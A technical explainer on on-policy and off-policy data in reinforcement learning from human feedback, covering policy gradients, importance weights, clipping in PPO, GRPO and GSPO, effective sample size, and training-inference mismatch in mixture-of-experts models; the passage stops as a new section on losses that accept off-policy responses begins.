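# On-policy and off-policy data in reinforcement learning from human feedback

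## What on-policy and off-policy mean for a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give the kind of answer that people prefer. A program collects responses to prompts, gives each one a score that stands in for human opinion, and updates the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Responses are *on-policy* data if they come from the current version of the model at the time of the update. Responses from any other source, such as an earlier version of the same model, another company's model or a paid writer, are *off-policy* data.

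The vocabulary comes from general reinforcement learning, in which a *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. In RLHF the policy is the language model itself, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The model builds a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a product:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\;\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x,y_1)\;\pi_\theta(y_3\mid x,y_1,y_2)\cdots$$

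Here $\theta$ are the model's parameters and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ are the tokens in order, so each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and the text so far. With a robot or a game, the environment also adds some randomness. Appending a token to a text is deterministic, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, so all the randomness comes from the policy. Two sources answering the same prompts can therefore differ only in the probabilities they give to tokens.

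### The training pipeline

The classic recipe has three stages, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates with InstructGPT, a model whose methods OpenAI later used for ChatGPT. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. A base model, which so far can only continue text, trains on roughly 10,000 prompts with good answers, most of them written by people. The model learns to imitate these answers because each update raises the probability of the answer in the dataset.

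Next, annotators look at two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these preference pairs to train a *reward model*, a language model with a modified final layer that outputs a single score $r(x,y)$. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that only the gap between two scores matters:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

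If two responses have equal scores, an annotator is equally likely to prefer either one. If the first scores 1 point higher, the chance that the annotator prefers it is 73 per cent, and if it scores 3 points higher, the chance is about 95 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. InstructGPT's developers used about 33,000 prompts for this training.

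The reinforcement learning comes last, on about 31,000 prompts with no answers attached. The model writes its own, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the parameters towards a higher value of

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

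where $\mathcal D$ is the set of prompts. The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty for moving away from the *reference model* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and the number $\beta$ sets how heavily the penalty counts. *KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here it is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses that the trained model writes; averaging over the reference model's responses, with the ratio turned over, would give a different quantity. The penalty is there because the reward model makes mistakes, and Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, describe it as a guard against a policy that exploits them.

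For mathematics and code, the score can come from a program that checks the final answer or runs tests, rather than from people. This is called a *verifiable reward*, and it needs no learned reward model. Much of the recent research on off-policy data uses verifiable rewards, and Lambert notes that many such projects drop the KL penalty. The mathematics in the next few paragraphs applies to both kinds of reward. Experimental results carry over less reliably, because a learned reward model, unlike a checker, may be less accurate on unfamiliar responses than on familiar ones.

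### Where the source of the responses enters

The objective contains an average over every response that the model could write, and nobody can list them all. Policy-gradient methods estimate the average from samples. The derivation turns on one identity, $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. Differentiating the average score gives a sum over responses of $r\,\nabla\pi_\theta$; the identity puts a factor $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ back in front of each term, and a sum with that factor in front is an average over the model's own responses. For a single prompt $x$, the resulting update direction, which the algorithm then averages over prompts, is

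$$g(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;A(x,y)\big]$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the change in parameters that makes response $y$ more likely. The factor $A(x,y)$ is the *advantage*, which is how much better the response scored than expected for its prompt. A simple way to get an advantage is to sample several responses to one prompt and subtract their mean score from each score. If four responses score 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the mean is 1 and the advantages are $+1$, $0$, $-0.5$ and $-0.5$. The update makes the first response more likely and the last two less likely, and the second response contributes nothing to it. The KL penalty fits into the same formula if the algorithm subtracts $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from the score before computing the advantage.

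Three common algorithms are built on this formula. REINFORCE, the oldest, uses each sample for one update and then discards it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, makes several updates from the same batch and limits how far they can move the model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) resembles PPO but calculates its advantages from a group of responses to one prompt, as in the example above, usually dividing them by the spread of the scores.

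All of them assume the condition under the expectation sign, $y\sim\pi_\theta$. The *learner policy* is the version of the model that the update changes, and the *behaviour policy*, $\mu$, is whatever generated the responses. The formula holds when the two are the same. If they differ and the algorithm doesn't correct for it, it averages over the wrong distribution, and the result is in general not the gradient of the objective.

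A toy case shows what goes wrong. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, $a$ and $b$, and both score 1. Neither is better, so the right update is no update. Let the model have a single parameter, the log-odds of $a$ against $b$, and let it currently write $a$ with probability $p$. With raw scores in place of advantages, the average update over the learner's own samples is $p(1-p)-(1-p)p=0$, as it should be. Now let a behaviour policy write $a$ with probability $q$. The average update becomes

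$$q(1-p)-(1-q)p=q-p$$

With $p=0.5$ and $q=0.9$, the learner moves towards $a$ by 0.4 units per step only because $a$ turned up more often, so it is imitating the source of its data. Subtracting the expected score of 1 from both responses' scores fixes the problem in this case but not in general, because the proof that such a subtraction leaves the average update unchanged assumes samples from the learner.

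One remedy is to multiply each sample by an importance weight, which is the learner's probability of the response divided by the behaviour policy's. Another is to use a loss that doesn't contain that expectation. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), for example, learns from pairs of a preferred and a rejected response, regardless of who wrote them.

With on-policy sampling, the learner writes new responses, but their scores still come from a reward model fitted to older human comparisons. Tajwar and colleagues therefore classify even on-policy RLHF as a form of *offline* reinforcement learning, in which a policy trains against a model of the world learned from fixed data.

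### Online and offline are a separate question

*Online* training keeps generating new responses while it runs, whereas *offline* training uses a dataset fixed beforehand. "Online" describes when the responses are generated, and "on-policy" describes who or what generates them, though the two tend to occur together and people often treat the terms as synonyms. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, and they count replayed responses from a model's own earlier versions as off-policy.

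An experiment at Meta illustrates the difference between online and on-policy training. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept two copies of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, one that trained and one that generated responses, and copied the trained weights to the generator after every $s$ updates. With $s=1$, as in their GRPO runs, the generator is always up to date, so training is both online and on-policy. With $s=100$, a setting they used for DPO, new responses keep arriving throughout training, so the run is online (they call it "semi-online"). But the generator can be up to 99 updates behind the model being trained, so most of the data are off-policy.

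Training with DPO on a public dataset is a familiar example of learning that is both offline and off-policy. In UltraFeedback, a standard choice of dataset, models other than the one being trained wrote the responses, and a stronger model ranked them.

The remaining combination, offline and on-policy, is nearly a contradiction, because a fixed dataset can start out on-policy but stops being so once the model is updated. Lanchantin and colleagues came as close as possible with $s=\infty$, where the starting model wrote all the responses before training and DPO then ran on that fixed set. The model being trained matched the one that wrote the responses only at the first update, and the gap between them widened until the run ended.

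### A matter of degree

The usual measure of the gap is *staleness*, or policy lag, which is the number of updates the learner has made since a response was generated. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026), a paper on reasoning tasks with automatically checked answers, expresses this in rounds. A response generated in round $k$ is on-policy if the learner uses it in round $k$ and off-policy if the learner uses it again in a later round $t$, when its age is $t-k$ rounds.

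The age of a batch is only a proxy for how far the model has moved since generating it. A hundred tiny updates may change the model less than one large one. The distance can also vary across a response, so a batch can be stale enough to harm training even when most of its tokens still count as on-policy. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), a token-level test on a model with eight billion parameters still accepted 80 to 95 per cent of tokens as on-policy when the learner made 16 updates from each batch. Yet average benchmark accuracy fell for all three algorithms tested as the number of updates per batch rose from 4 to 16. The benchmarks did not involve human judgement.

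In practice, the distance is never exactly zero. Large training systems generate text with one piece of software and compute updates with another, and Lambert explains that the two give slightly different probabilities even with identical parameters, because they do the arithmetic differently. Starting from that minimum distance, the sources of off-policy data are as follows, roughly from nearest to farthest.

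1. Later updates from one batch. The learner generates a batch, makes an update from it, and is then no longer the model that wrote it. Lambert gives one to four updates per batch as common practice. Yang and colleagues still file PPO and GRPO under on-policy methods, on the ground that these algorithms only correct for a small drift within one round. That is a fair label for the algorithm. The data in the second and later updates are slightly off-policy all the same.

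2. Responses that the system generated while the learner was changing. In asynchronous training some processors write and others update, and neither group waits for the other. A long answer may arrive several updates after the model began it. This lag adds to the one from batch reuse: in the runs with verifiable rewards that *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) describes, both were present at once, and the experimenters read the actual version gaps off the training logs.

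3. Stored responses from much earlier. A *replay buffer* keeps old responses and their scores so that later updates can draw on them again. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) reaches a similar distance by another route. Its method, for mathematics with checked answers, freezes the model, generates one very large batch, and makes many updates from it before generating the next. As *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (2026) notes, the learner can end up far from the policy that wrote the data simply because optimisation has gone on for long enough.

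4. Responses from other models, often stronger ones. Here the distance does not start at zero and grow; it is there from the first update. The behaviour policy's probabilities may also be unavailable. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* allows for demonstrations from sources whose identity nobody recorded, and without probabilities there is no importance weight to compute.

5. Responses from people. A human writer has no token probabilities to record, and may phrase things in ways that the model would almost never produce.

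The order is approximate, because a sibling model that shares most of the learner's training may well be closer to the learner than a much earlier version of the learner is.

### A looser usage

"On-policy" has a weaker meaning in preference data collection. Lambert notes that practitioners use it for comparisons between responses from the current *family* of models, such as the checkpoint that has just finished supervised fine-tuning and is about to enter RLHF. The preference data for the open model Tülu 3 fits this usage, since it included some responses from the model in training and others from a wider pool of models. Lambert uses the term even more loosely in his account of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. He calls the first fine-tuning set "on-policy" although its samples came from R1-Zero, a checkpoint that had already been through reinforcement learning, and were used to train DeepSeek-V3-Base,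 which had not.

The term "on-policy" is used loosely for preference data because human comparisons arrive in batches. In Lambert's example of a smaller contract, worth about half a million dollars, the data arrives over six weeks, and no annotator can judge a response in the time between two updates. Under the strict definition, any human preference dataset would stop being on-policy at the model's next update. The best data anyone can buy comes from a closely related model, and Lambert cites research in which such data worked better for RLHF than popular datasets pooled from many models. The policy gradient, however, requires data that is on-policy in the strict sense, so a dataset that its makers call on-policy can still need the corrections that off-policy data needs.

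Developers accept off-policy data partly because using only on-policy data is expensive. A reasoning model can spend 10,000 to 100,000 tokens or more on one answer, and if the system waits for every answer in a batch before updating the model, most of the processors sit idle until the slowest one is done. Human labels also cost too much to throw away each time the model changes. In addition, a model can't learn from successes it never has, and Zhao and colleagues observe that responses from outside can show it behaviour that it would not yet produce reliably by itself.

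## Importance weights and why long responses strain them

The policy gradient is an average over the learner policy's own responses, but off-policy data follow a different distribution. Importance weights correct for this by counting a response more if the learner is more likely to produce it than the behaviour policy is, and less if the learner is less likely to. The correction is exact on average, but its noise can grow exponentially with the length of the response. Common algorithms therefore replace the exact weights with more stable substitutes, which introduce bias.

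### Reweighting an average

Let $f(y)$ be any quantity that depends on a response. Its average over the learner's responses is a sum, and multiplying and dividing each term by $\mu(y\mid x)$ leaves the sum unchanged:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[f(y)]=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,f(y)=\sum_y \mu(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\,f(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[w(y)\,f(y)\big]$$

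The factor $w(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x)$ is the importance weight. If $f$ is the advantage times $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, the right-hand side is the policy gradient, which can be estimated from the behaviour policy's responses. With other choices of $f$, the same weights can be used to refit a reward model to newer responses. The behaviour policy must give some probability to every response that matters to the learner, because no weight can make up for a response that never appears in the data.

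Suppose a prompt has three possible responses:

| Response | Behaviour probability | Learner probability | Weight | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| $b$ | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 1 |
| $c$ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 2 |

The learner's true average reward is $0.3\times1+0.5\times2=1.3$. Averaging the behaviour policy's responses without weights gives $0.4\times1+0.1\times2=0.6$, less than half the true value. Averaging them with weights gives $0.4\times0.75\times1+0.1\times5\times2=1.3$, which matches it.

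That is the average over infinitely many samples. Response $c$ is missing from 35 per cent of batches of ten, and the weighted estimate then can't exceed 0.75. Each appearance of $c$ adds 1.0, so two or more appearances, which happen in 26 per cent of batches, make the estimate at least 2.0. The estimates are right on average, but about six batches in ten give an estimate far from 1.3.

The *effective sample size* (ESS) expresses this loss as a number of samples. For a batch of $B$ responses, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, use the standard definition

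$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

which equals $B$ when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. If ten responses arrive in exactly the expected proportions (five $a$, four $b$, one $c$), the weights sum to 10 and their squares to 28.05, so the ESS is 3.6. In large batches the share of effective samples tends to $1/\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]$, here $1/2.805$ or about 36 per cent.

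The ESS is only a rule of thumb. The variance of an estimate is roughly proportional to 1/ESS if the weights are largely unrelated to the quantity being averaged. In the example, the largest weight falls on the largest reward, so the variance of the weighted average is 14 times that of an on-policy average instead of the 2.8 times this rule predicts. Dividing by the sum of the weights rather than by the number of responses lowers the factor to about 2.3 in large batches but adds a slight bias. A batch can also have a high ESS and still represent the learner poorly. Five copies of $a$ and five of $b$ have an ESS of 9.2 out of 10, although the batch contains no example of the response that the learner writes half the time.

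Some systems load new parameters while a response is half written, so several versions of the model generate parts of it. According to Tong, Li and Sheng's *Importance Sampling Done Right with Off-Policy Data in Fully-Utilized LLM RL Systems* (2026), the weighted average remains unbiased if the denominator uses each token's probability under the version that generated it. The variance may be lower than if the oldest version had generated the whole response, because the later tokens come from versions closer to the learner.

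### Why length hurts

The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, and so is its weight:

$$w(y)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} r_t,\qquad r_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Under the behaviour policy, each token ratio $r_t$ averages exactly 1, but its square averages slightly more than 1. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) assumes for this calculation that the ratios at different positions are independent. Under that assumption, the expected squares multiply.

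If the squared ratio for each token has an expected value of 1.01, a typical ratio differs from 1 by about 10 per cent. The expected squared weight of a 300-token chat answer is then about 20, so twenty samples give an effective sample size of about one. The expected squared weight rises to $1.01^{1000}\approx21{,}000$ at 1,000 tokens, and to a 44-digit number at 10,000 tokens, an ordinary length for a reasoning model. To keep the effective sample size at half the actual number of samples, the typical deviation would have to shrink to 2.6 per cent for 1,000 tokens and 0.8 per cent for 10,000.

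Token ratios in real text aren't independent, but the growth predicted by assuming independence still appears in practice. Zhang and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on competition mathematics with checked answers and measured the logarithm of the running product of ratios. Its standard deviation grew in proportion to the square root of the position in the response, as it would for independent terms.

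### What a single token's ratio leaves out

The gradient for a response is a sum with one term per token. If the advantage at position $t$ depends only on the text through that token, the correct weight for that term is the product of the ratios through $t$. The later ratios average 1 whatever came before, so including them adds noise without removing any bias.

PPO and GRPO go much further and keep only $r_t$. This ratio corrects for how likely the learner is to choose a token after a given prefix, but not for how likely it is to reach that prefix. Suppose the behaviour policy starts a proof with induction 10 per cent of the time and the learner does so 50 per cent of the time, and both continue identically after the opening. Every token ratio after the opening is then 1, so the update weights the rest of these proofs as if the learner wrote them 10 per cent of the time instead of 50.

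Zhang and colleagues restored the missing factor in their method, CTPO, which weights each token by the running product and widens the permitted range for that product with $\sqrt t$. With a fixed range, up to 20 per cent of late tokens fell outside it, but almost no early ones did. On four mathematics competitions, where the models could run Python code, the 14-billion-parameter model averaged 58.8 per cent with CTPO, 55.5 with GSPO (described below) and 54.6 with GRPO. The four-billion-parameter model averaged 51.4 with CTPO, 47.7 with GSPO and 43.2 with GRPO. The proof that the running product is unbiased doesn't fully cover these runs, because in practice the method gives every token the same advantage, computed from the final answer, which depends on a continuation that the older policy generated.

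### Clipping each token

For each token, PPO maximises

$$\min\big(r_tA_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(r_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

where "clip" moves any value outside the range to the nearer end. Take $\varepsilon=0.2$ and a token that had probability 0.10 when the model wrote it. If its advantage is positive, the expression stops growing once the learner gives the token a probability above 0.12. The gradient there is zero, and the token contributes nothing more to updates from this batch. If its advantage is negative, the same happens once the probability falls below 0.08.

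Clipping limits a token's weight in only one direction. A token with a negative advantage may have become more likely since the model wrote it, perhaps because updates on other responses raised its probability. Clipping doesn't apply in that case, so the token's weight has no upper bound, as Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*.

GRPO uses the same expression with the group-based advantage, which is identical for every token of a response. Both algorithms are biased because they omit the prefix factor and because clipping removes some tokens from the gradient. The bias stays small as long as the learner stays close to the policy that wrote the batch, which clipping is supposed to ensure. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, explain why it sometimes fails. In the usual setting, every ratio is 1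 at the first update from a batch, so clipping has no effect on that update. If the update is large, it can move the learner far outside the clipping range, where the clipped tokens have zero gradient and the clipped objective does nothing to bring their ratios back.

The ratios may matter less than the clipping. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* compares GRPO variants on an eight-billion-parameter model and four mathematics benchmarks. Standard GRPO averaged 49.1 per cent, and keeping the ratios but removing the clipping gave 48.1. Setting every weight to 1, which removes the correction entirely, gave 47.3, less than two points below standard GRPO.

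### One ratio for the whole response

Zheng and colleagues, at Alibaba's Qwen team, blame per-token importance weights for the collapses they saw when training large models with GRPO. They argue that importance weighting relies on averaging over many samples from one distribution, but each token is a single draw from its own next-token distribution, so its weight adds noise without correcting anything. They also argue that the correction should apply to the whole response, because the reward does.

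The first argument is too strong, because a weighted estimate from one sample is still unbiased and the optimiser averages over thousands of tokens. GRPO's ratios are flawed because they both have variance and leave out the prefix.

Their alternative, group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), takes the geometric mean of the token ratios and clips that:

$$s(y)=\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big)^{1/T}$$

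The $T$-th root keeps $s$ in a narrow band whatever the response's length. In the Qwen team's experiments, the clipping range was 0.9997 to 1.0004, compared with 0.8 to 1.27 for GRPO. For a response of 1,000 tokens, $s=1.0004$ means that the learner has become about 1.5 times as likely to write the whole response. For 10,000 tokens, it means about 55 times as likely, so a fixed range allows a much larger change in the probability of a long response.

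The geometric mean is biased as an importance weight, and its range is so narrow that it hardly reweights anything. GSPO mostly acts as a filter that drops whole responses that have drifted too far. A test in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025), using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems, supports this reading. The learning curves with and without GSPO's weights mostly overlapped, as long as the clipping stayed in place.

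It seems to work well as a filter. Zheng and colleagues trained the same kind of model with four updates per batch, and GSPO learned faster than GRPO on mathematics and programming benchmarks, although it discarded about a hundred times as many tokens. They later used GSPO for the released Qwen3 models.

### Capping, dropping and accepting

Truncation replaces a weight $w$ with $\min(w,C)$. Masking drops any sample whose weight lies outside a chosen interval. In the three-response example, a cap of 2 raises the effective share of the samples from 36 to 70 per cent, but it lowers the estimated reward from 1.3 to 0.7, close to the uncorrected 0.6. Masking every weight above 2 gives an estimate of 0.3, which is worse than no correction. Both rules act on the responses whose probability under the learner has grown by the largest factor since the data were collected, which are the ones the old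 data under-represent.

*Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* introduces Selective Importance Sampling, which borrows from rejection sampling, a classical way to turn draws from one distribution into draws from another. At each position, the algorithm finds $M_t$, the largest ratio of any token in the vocabulary, and accepts the sampled token, whose ratio is $r_t$, with probability $r_t/M_t$. Accepted tokens follow the learner's distribution exactly, given the prefix, so they get weight 1, while rejected tokens keep their ordinary ratios. To save time, the algorithm searches only the ten tokens most likely under the old policy, and with this shortcut the method makes each training step about 1 per cent longer.

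The paper claims that weight 1 introduces "zero bias", which is true only of the accepted tokens. If each response in the example is a single token, the test accepts $a$, $b$ and $c$ with probabilities 0.08, 0.15 and 1. The accepted responses average 1.3, the true value, but they make up only a fifth of the data. Including the rejected responses with their old weights gives an overall average of 0.515, which is further from the truth than using no weights. The old weights are wrong for the rejected responses because rejection has changed their distribution.

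The paper's theoretical argument has a similar gap. It bounds the difference between token-level and response-level gradients by a quantity that grows with $\sum_t|\log r_t|$, and setting accepted ratios to 1 shrinks that sum. But setting every ratio to 1 would reduce the sum to zero without correcting for off-policy data at all.

Even so, the method raised GRPO's mathematics average in the experiments from 49.1 to 52.6 per cent on the eight-billion-parameter model and from 51.3 to 57.7 per cent on the 30-billion-parameter one. It also stayed ahead of its baselines as the number of updates per batch rose to 16. These gains are more likely to come from lower variance than from a more accurate correction. *Jackpot* (2026) describes a stricter version that excludes unwanted tokens from the update altogether, which in the example would mean discarding four responses in five. The paper lists low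 sample efficiency as one of the main difficulties with this version.

### Effective sample size as a warning sign

Huang and colleagues, at MIT and NVIDIA, kept the weight of the whole response, truncated it at 8, and tracked the ESS while generation ran several updates behind training. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics, using responses up to 10 updates old. The ESS as a share of the batch declined and then collapsed. The KL divergence between the generating and learning policies then jumped, and reward and accuracy fell sharply. The same sequence occurred on grade-school word problems and on an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. In every case, the reward came from an automatic check of the answer.

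Low ESS doesn't destabilize training by itself. The problem is taking full-sized steps based on only a handful of responses. When the researchers cut the learning rate to a tenth of its original value, the ESS was about as low as before, but training was more stable, though slower and less accurate in the end.

Their method, variance-controlled policy optimisation (VCPO), adjusts the step to the evidence. Practitioners who use the Adam family of optimisers often scale the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. VCPO applies that rule to the effective batch:

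$$\eta_{\text{eff}}=\eta\,\sqrt{\frac{\rho_{\text{off}}}{\rho_{\text{on}}}},\qquad \rho=\frac{\mathrm{ESS}}{B}$$

The denominator is the share that the same system reaches in on-policy training. If that share were 100 per cent, a batch with an effective share of 36 per cent would get 0.6 times the normal learning rate. VCPO calculates the ESS from the weights before truncation, so the cap can't inflate it.

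VCPO also changes the baseline, the number it subtracts from each reward. The usual baseline is the mean reward. VCPO uses the value that minimises the variance of the weighted gradient:

$$b^*=\frac{\sum_i w_i^2\,\lVert g_i\rVert^2R_i}{\sum_i w_i^2\,\lVert g_i\rVert^2},\qquad g_i=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

Responses with large weights and large gradients cause most of the noise, so they influence the baseline most. Subtracting a constant from off-policy rewards can bias the update, as the earlier two-response example showed. Exact importance weights remove that bias, but truncated weights remove only part of it. The extra bookkeeping made each training step take 19 per cent longer.

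With responses up to 12 updates old, most of the rival methods collapsed on the word problems. Truncation and masking failed at thresholds of both 2 and 8, and GSPO didn't reliably prevent collapse either. VCPO remained stable and matched training without lag. The costs and results for the seven-billion-parameter model were as follows:

| Task | Lag with VCPO | Accuracy without lag | Accuracy with VCPO | GPU hours without lag | GPU hours with VCPO |
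|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 10 | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143 | 90 |
| MATH-500 | 10 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134 | 93 |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 2 | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420 | 169 |

Huang and colleagues then raised the lag to 128 updates, and the seven-billion-parameter model still trained stably and performed about as well as in the run without lag. This was a stress test rather than a recommended setting, since the time savings had already levelled off at a lag of 10. The result shows that controlling the variance can keep exact-style weights usable even when the data is so far off-policy that the earlier arithmetic would suggest abandoning them. All the models were dense, meaning that they use every parameter to produce every token.

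In one setting from the tool-use runs, the reference share $\rho_{\text{on}}$ was surprisingly low, at 0.55 with no lag. Almost half of the effective sample was lost before any response was out of date.

### A mismatch without any lag

The loss occurs because, as mentioned earlier, the software that generates text and the software that computes gradients calculate different probabilities for the same tokens. The two programs add numbers in different orders and round them differently. These small differences multiply over the length of a response, which was up to 12,000 tokens in the tool-use runs.

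The usual procedure conceals the problem. Zheng and colleagues explain that developers normally have the training software recompute the old policy's probabilities, and the clipped ratio uses the recomputed values. At the first update every ratio is then exactly 1, as though the data were on-policy. A full correction needs two factors:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta^{\text{train}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{generate}}(y_t)}=\underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta^{\text{train}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{train}}(y_t)}}_{\text{updates since generation}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{train}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{generate}}(y_t)}}_{\text{software mismatch}}$$

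(The prefix is left out for brevity.) Clipping governs the factor for updates, and the correction for mismatch multiplies the clipped expression from outside.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured the second factor. They expressed each disagreement as a shift $\varepsilon$ in log-odds and found that its size hardly depends on how confident the model is in the token. Its effect on the ratio depends on that a great deal:

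$$k=p+(1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

where $p$ is the training software's probability for the token. A shift of 0.5 turns the ratio into 1.58 if $p=0.1$, but only into 1.006 if $p=0.99$. A fixed cap on the ratio therefore falls mainly on tokens about which the model was unsure.

In a dense model, the shifts cluster tightly around zero and are about as large as rounding errors would explain. In a mixture-of-experts model, some are very large. Each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. If two experts are almost tied, a rounding error can swap one for the other, which abruptly changes the layer's output and feeds into the routers of all later layers. Yu and colleagues found that extreme disagreements became more common as the two programs chose different experts in more layers. In a trained mixture-of-experts model, tokens with ratios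 above 1 accounted for 99.96 per cent of the variance of the weights.

Routers also drift during training. In a 48-layer Qwen3 model, Zheng and colleagues found that roughly 10 per cent of the experts chosen for the same response changed after a single update. Both factors in the formula therefore cause problems for mixture-of-experts models.

#### Fixes that reweight

Yu and colleagues compared the available corrections on three mixture-of-experts models. They trained each on grade-school word problems with checked answers and report the average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks over three runs:

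| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact token ratio | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| Truncated token ratio (TIS) | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| Masking by ratio (IcePop) | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| Masking by divergence (KPop) | 33.5 | 36.2 | 69.1 |
| GSPO | 28.9 | 36.5 | 69.2 |
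| 16-bit format with finer rounding (FP16) | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| Calibrated importance sampling | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

The last row is their own method. It caps the shift in log-odds rather than capping the ratio directly, which limits the ratio to $1+2.3(1-p)$. That limit is about 3.1 for a token with probability 0.1 and 1.02 for one with probability 0.99. The method came first on all three models, though its lead over IcePop on the first model is about as large as the variation between runs. On the other two models, no method changed the average by more than 1.7 points compared with no correction.

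The value of the cap affected accuracy much more than the number of tokens it truncated. A fixed cap of 1.13 truncated about as many tokens as the calibrated one, but average accuracy on Qwen1.5-MoE dropped to 8.9 per cent. Raising the smallest weights, the mirror image of capping the largest, reduced accuracy to 6.0 per cent.

GSPO's result on the first model counts against the Qwen team's claim that the method removes the instability of mixture-of-experts training. The team reasons that the probability of a whole response fluctuates less than the probabilities of its individual tokens, and its own runs with a larger model were stable. Yu and colleagues obtained good results with GSPO on the two other models, so the benefit seems to depend on the model and settings.

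#### Fixes at the source

Other fixes try to make the two programs agree. Switching from the common BF16 number format to FP16, which uses more of its 16 bits for precision, reduces rounding errors. But the two programs' routers can still make different choices, and Huang and colleagues found that under heavy lag the switch only postponed collapse. The mismatch also depends on hardware. Huang and colleagues deliberately ran their word-problem experiments on an older generation of NVIDIA processors, on which earlier researchers had seen training collapse from numerical mismatch alone, with no lag. Ritter and colleagues object that changes to the generation software slow it down and still leave a gap whenever generation lags behind training.

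Routing replay records which experts handled each token and makes the training software use the same ones. One variant records the experts the old policy chooses in the training software, and another, rollout routing replay, records those chosen in the generation software. Zheng and colleagues needed replay for GRPO to converge on their mixture-of-experts model, though it used extra memory and communication. Replay also works well with reweighting. In a test on the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, where an uncorrected GRPO variant collapsed, rollout routing replay and Selective Importance Sampling each removed part of the instability, and using both gave the highest accuracy.

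Replay also introduces a bias of its own, which Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyse in *PR²*. As the router changes over several updates, the recorded choices go out of date, and experts that the current router would select receive no gradient. *PR²* adds a small predictor to each router and trains it to predict which experts the router will prefer a few updates later. The model generates responses with the predicted experts, and training replays those choices. With GRPO on the same Qwen3 model, accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition reached 40.3 per cent, about 12 points above ordinary replay and 9 above GSPO.

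## Losses that accept responses from any source

Importance weights correct an average that should be taken over the learner's own responses. Another family of methods avoids that average. The KL penalty implies an equation that the best policy satisfies for each individual response, and these methods train the model to satisfy it on whatever responses are available.

### The best policy in closed form

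Take one prompt $x$ and the RLHF objective with its KL penalty. If the policy can be any probability distribution at all, the best one has an exact formula:

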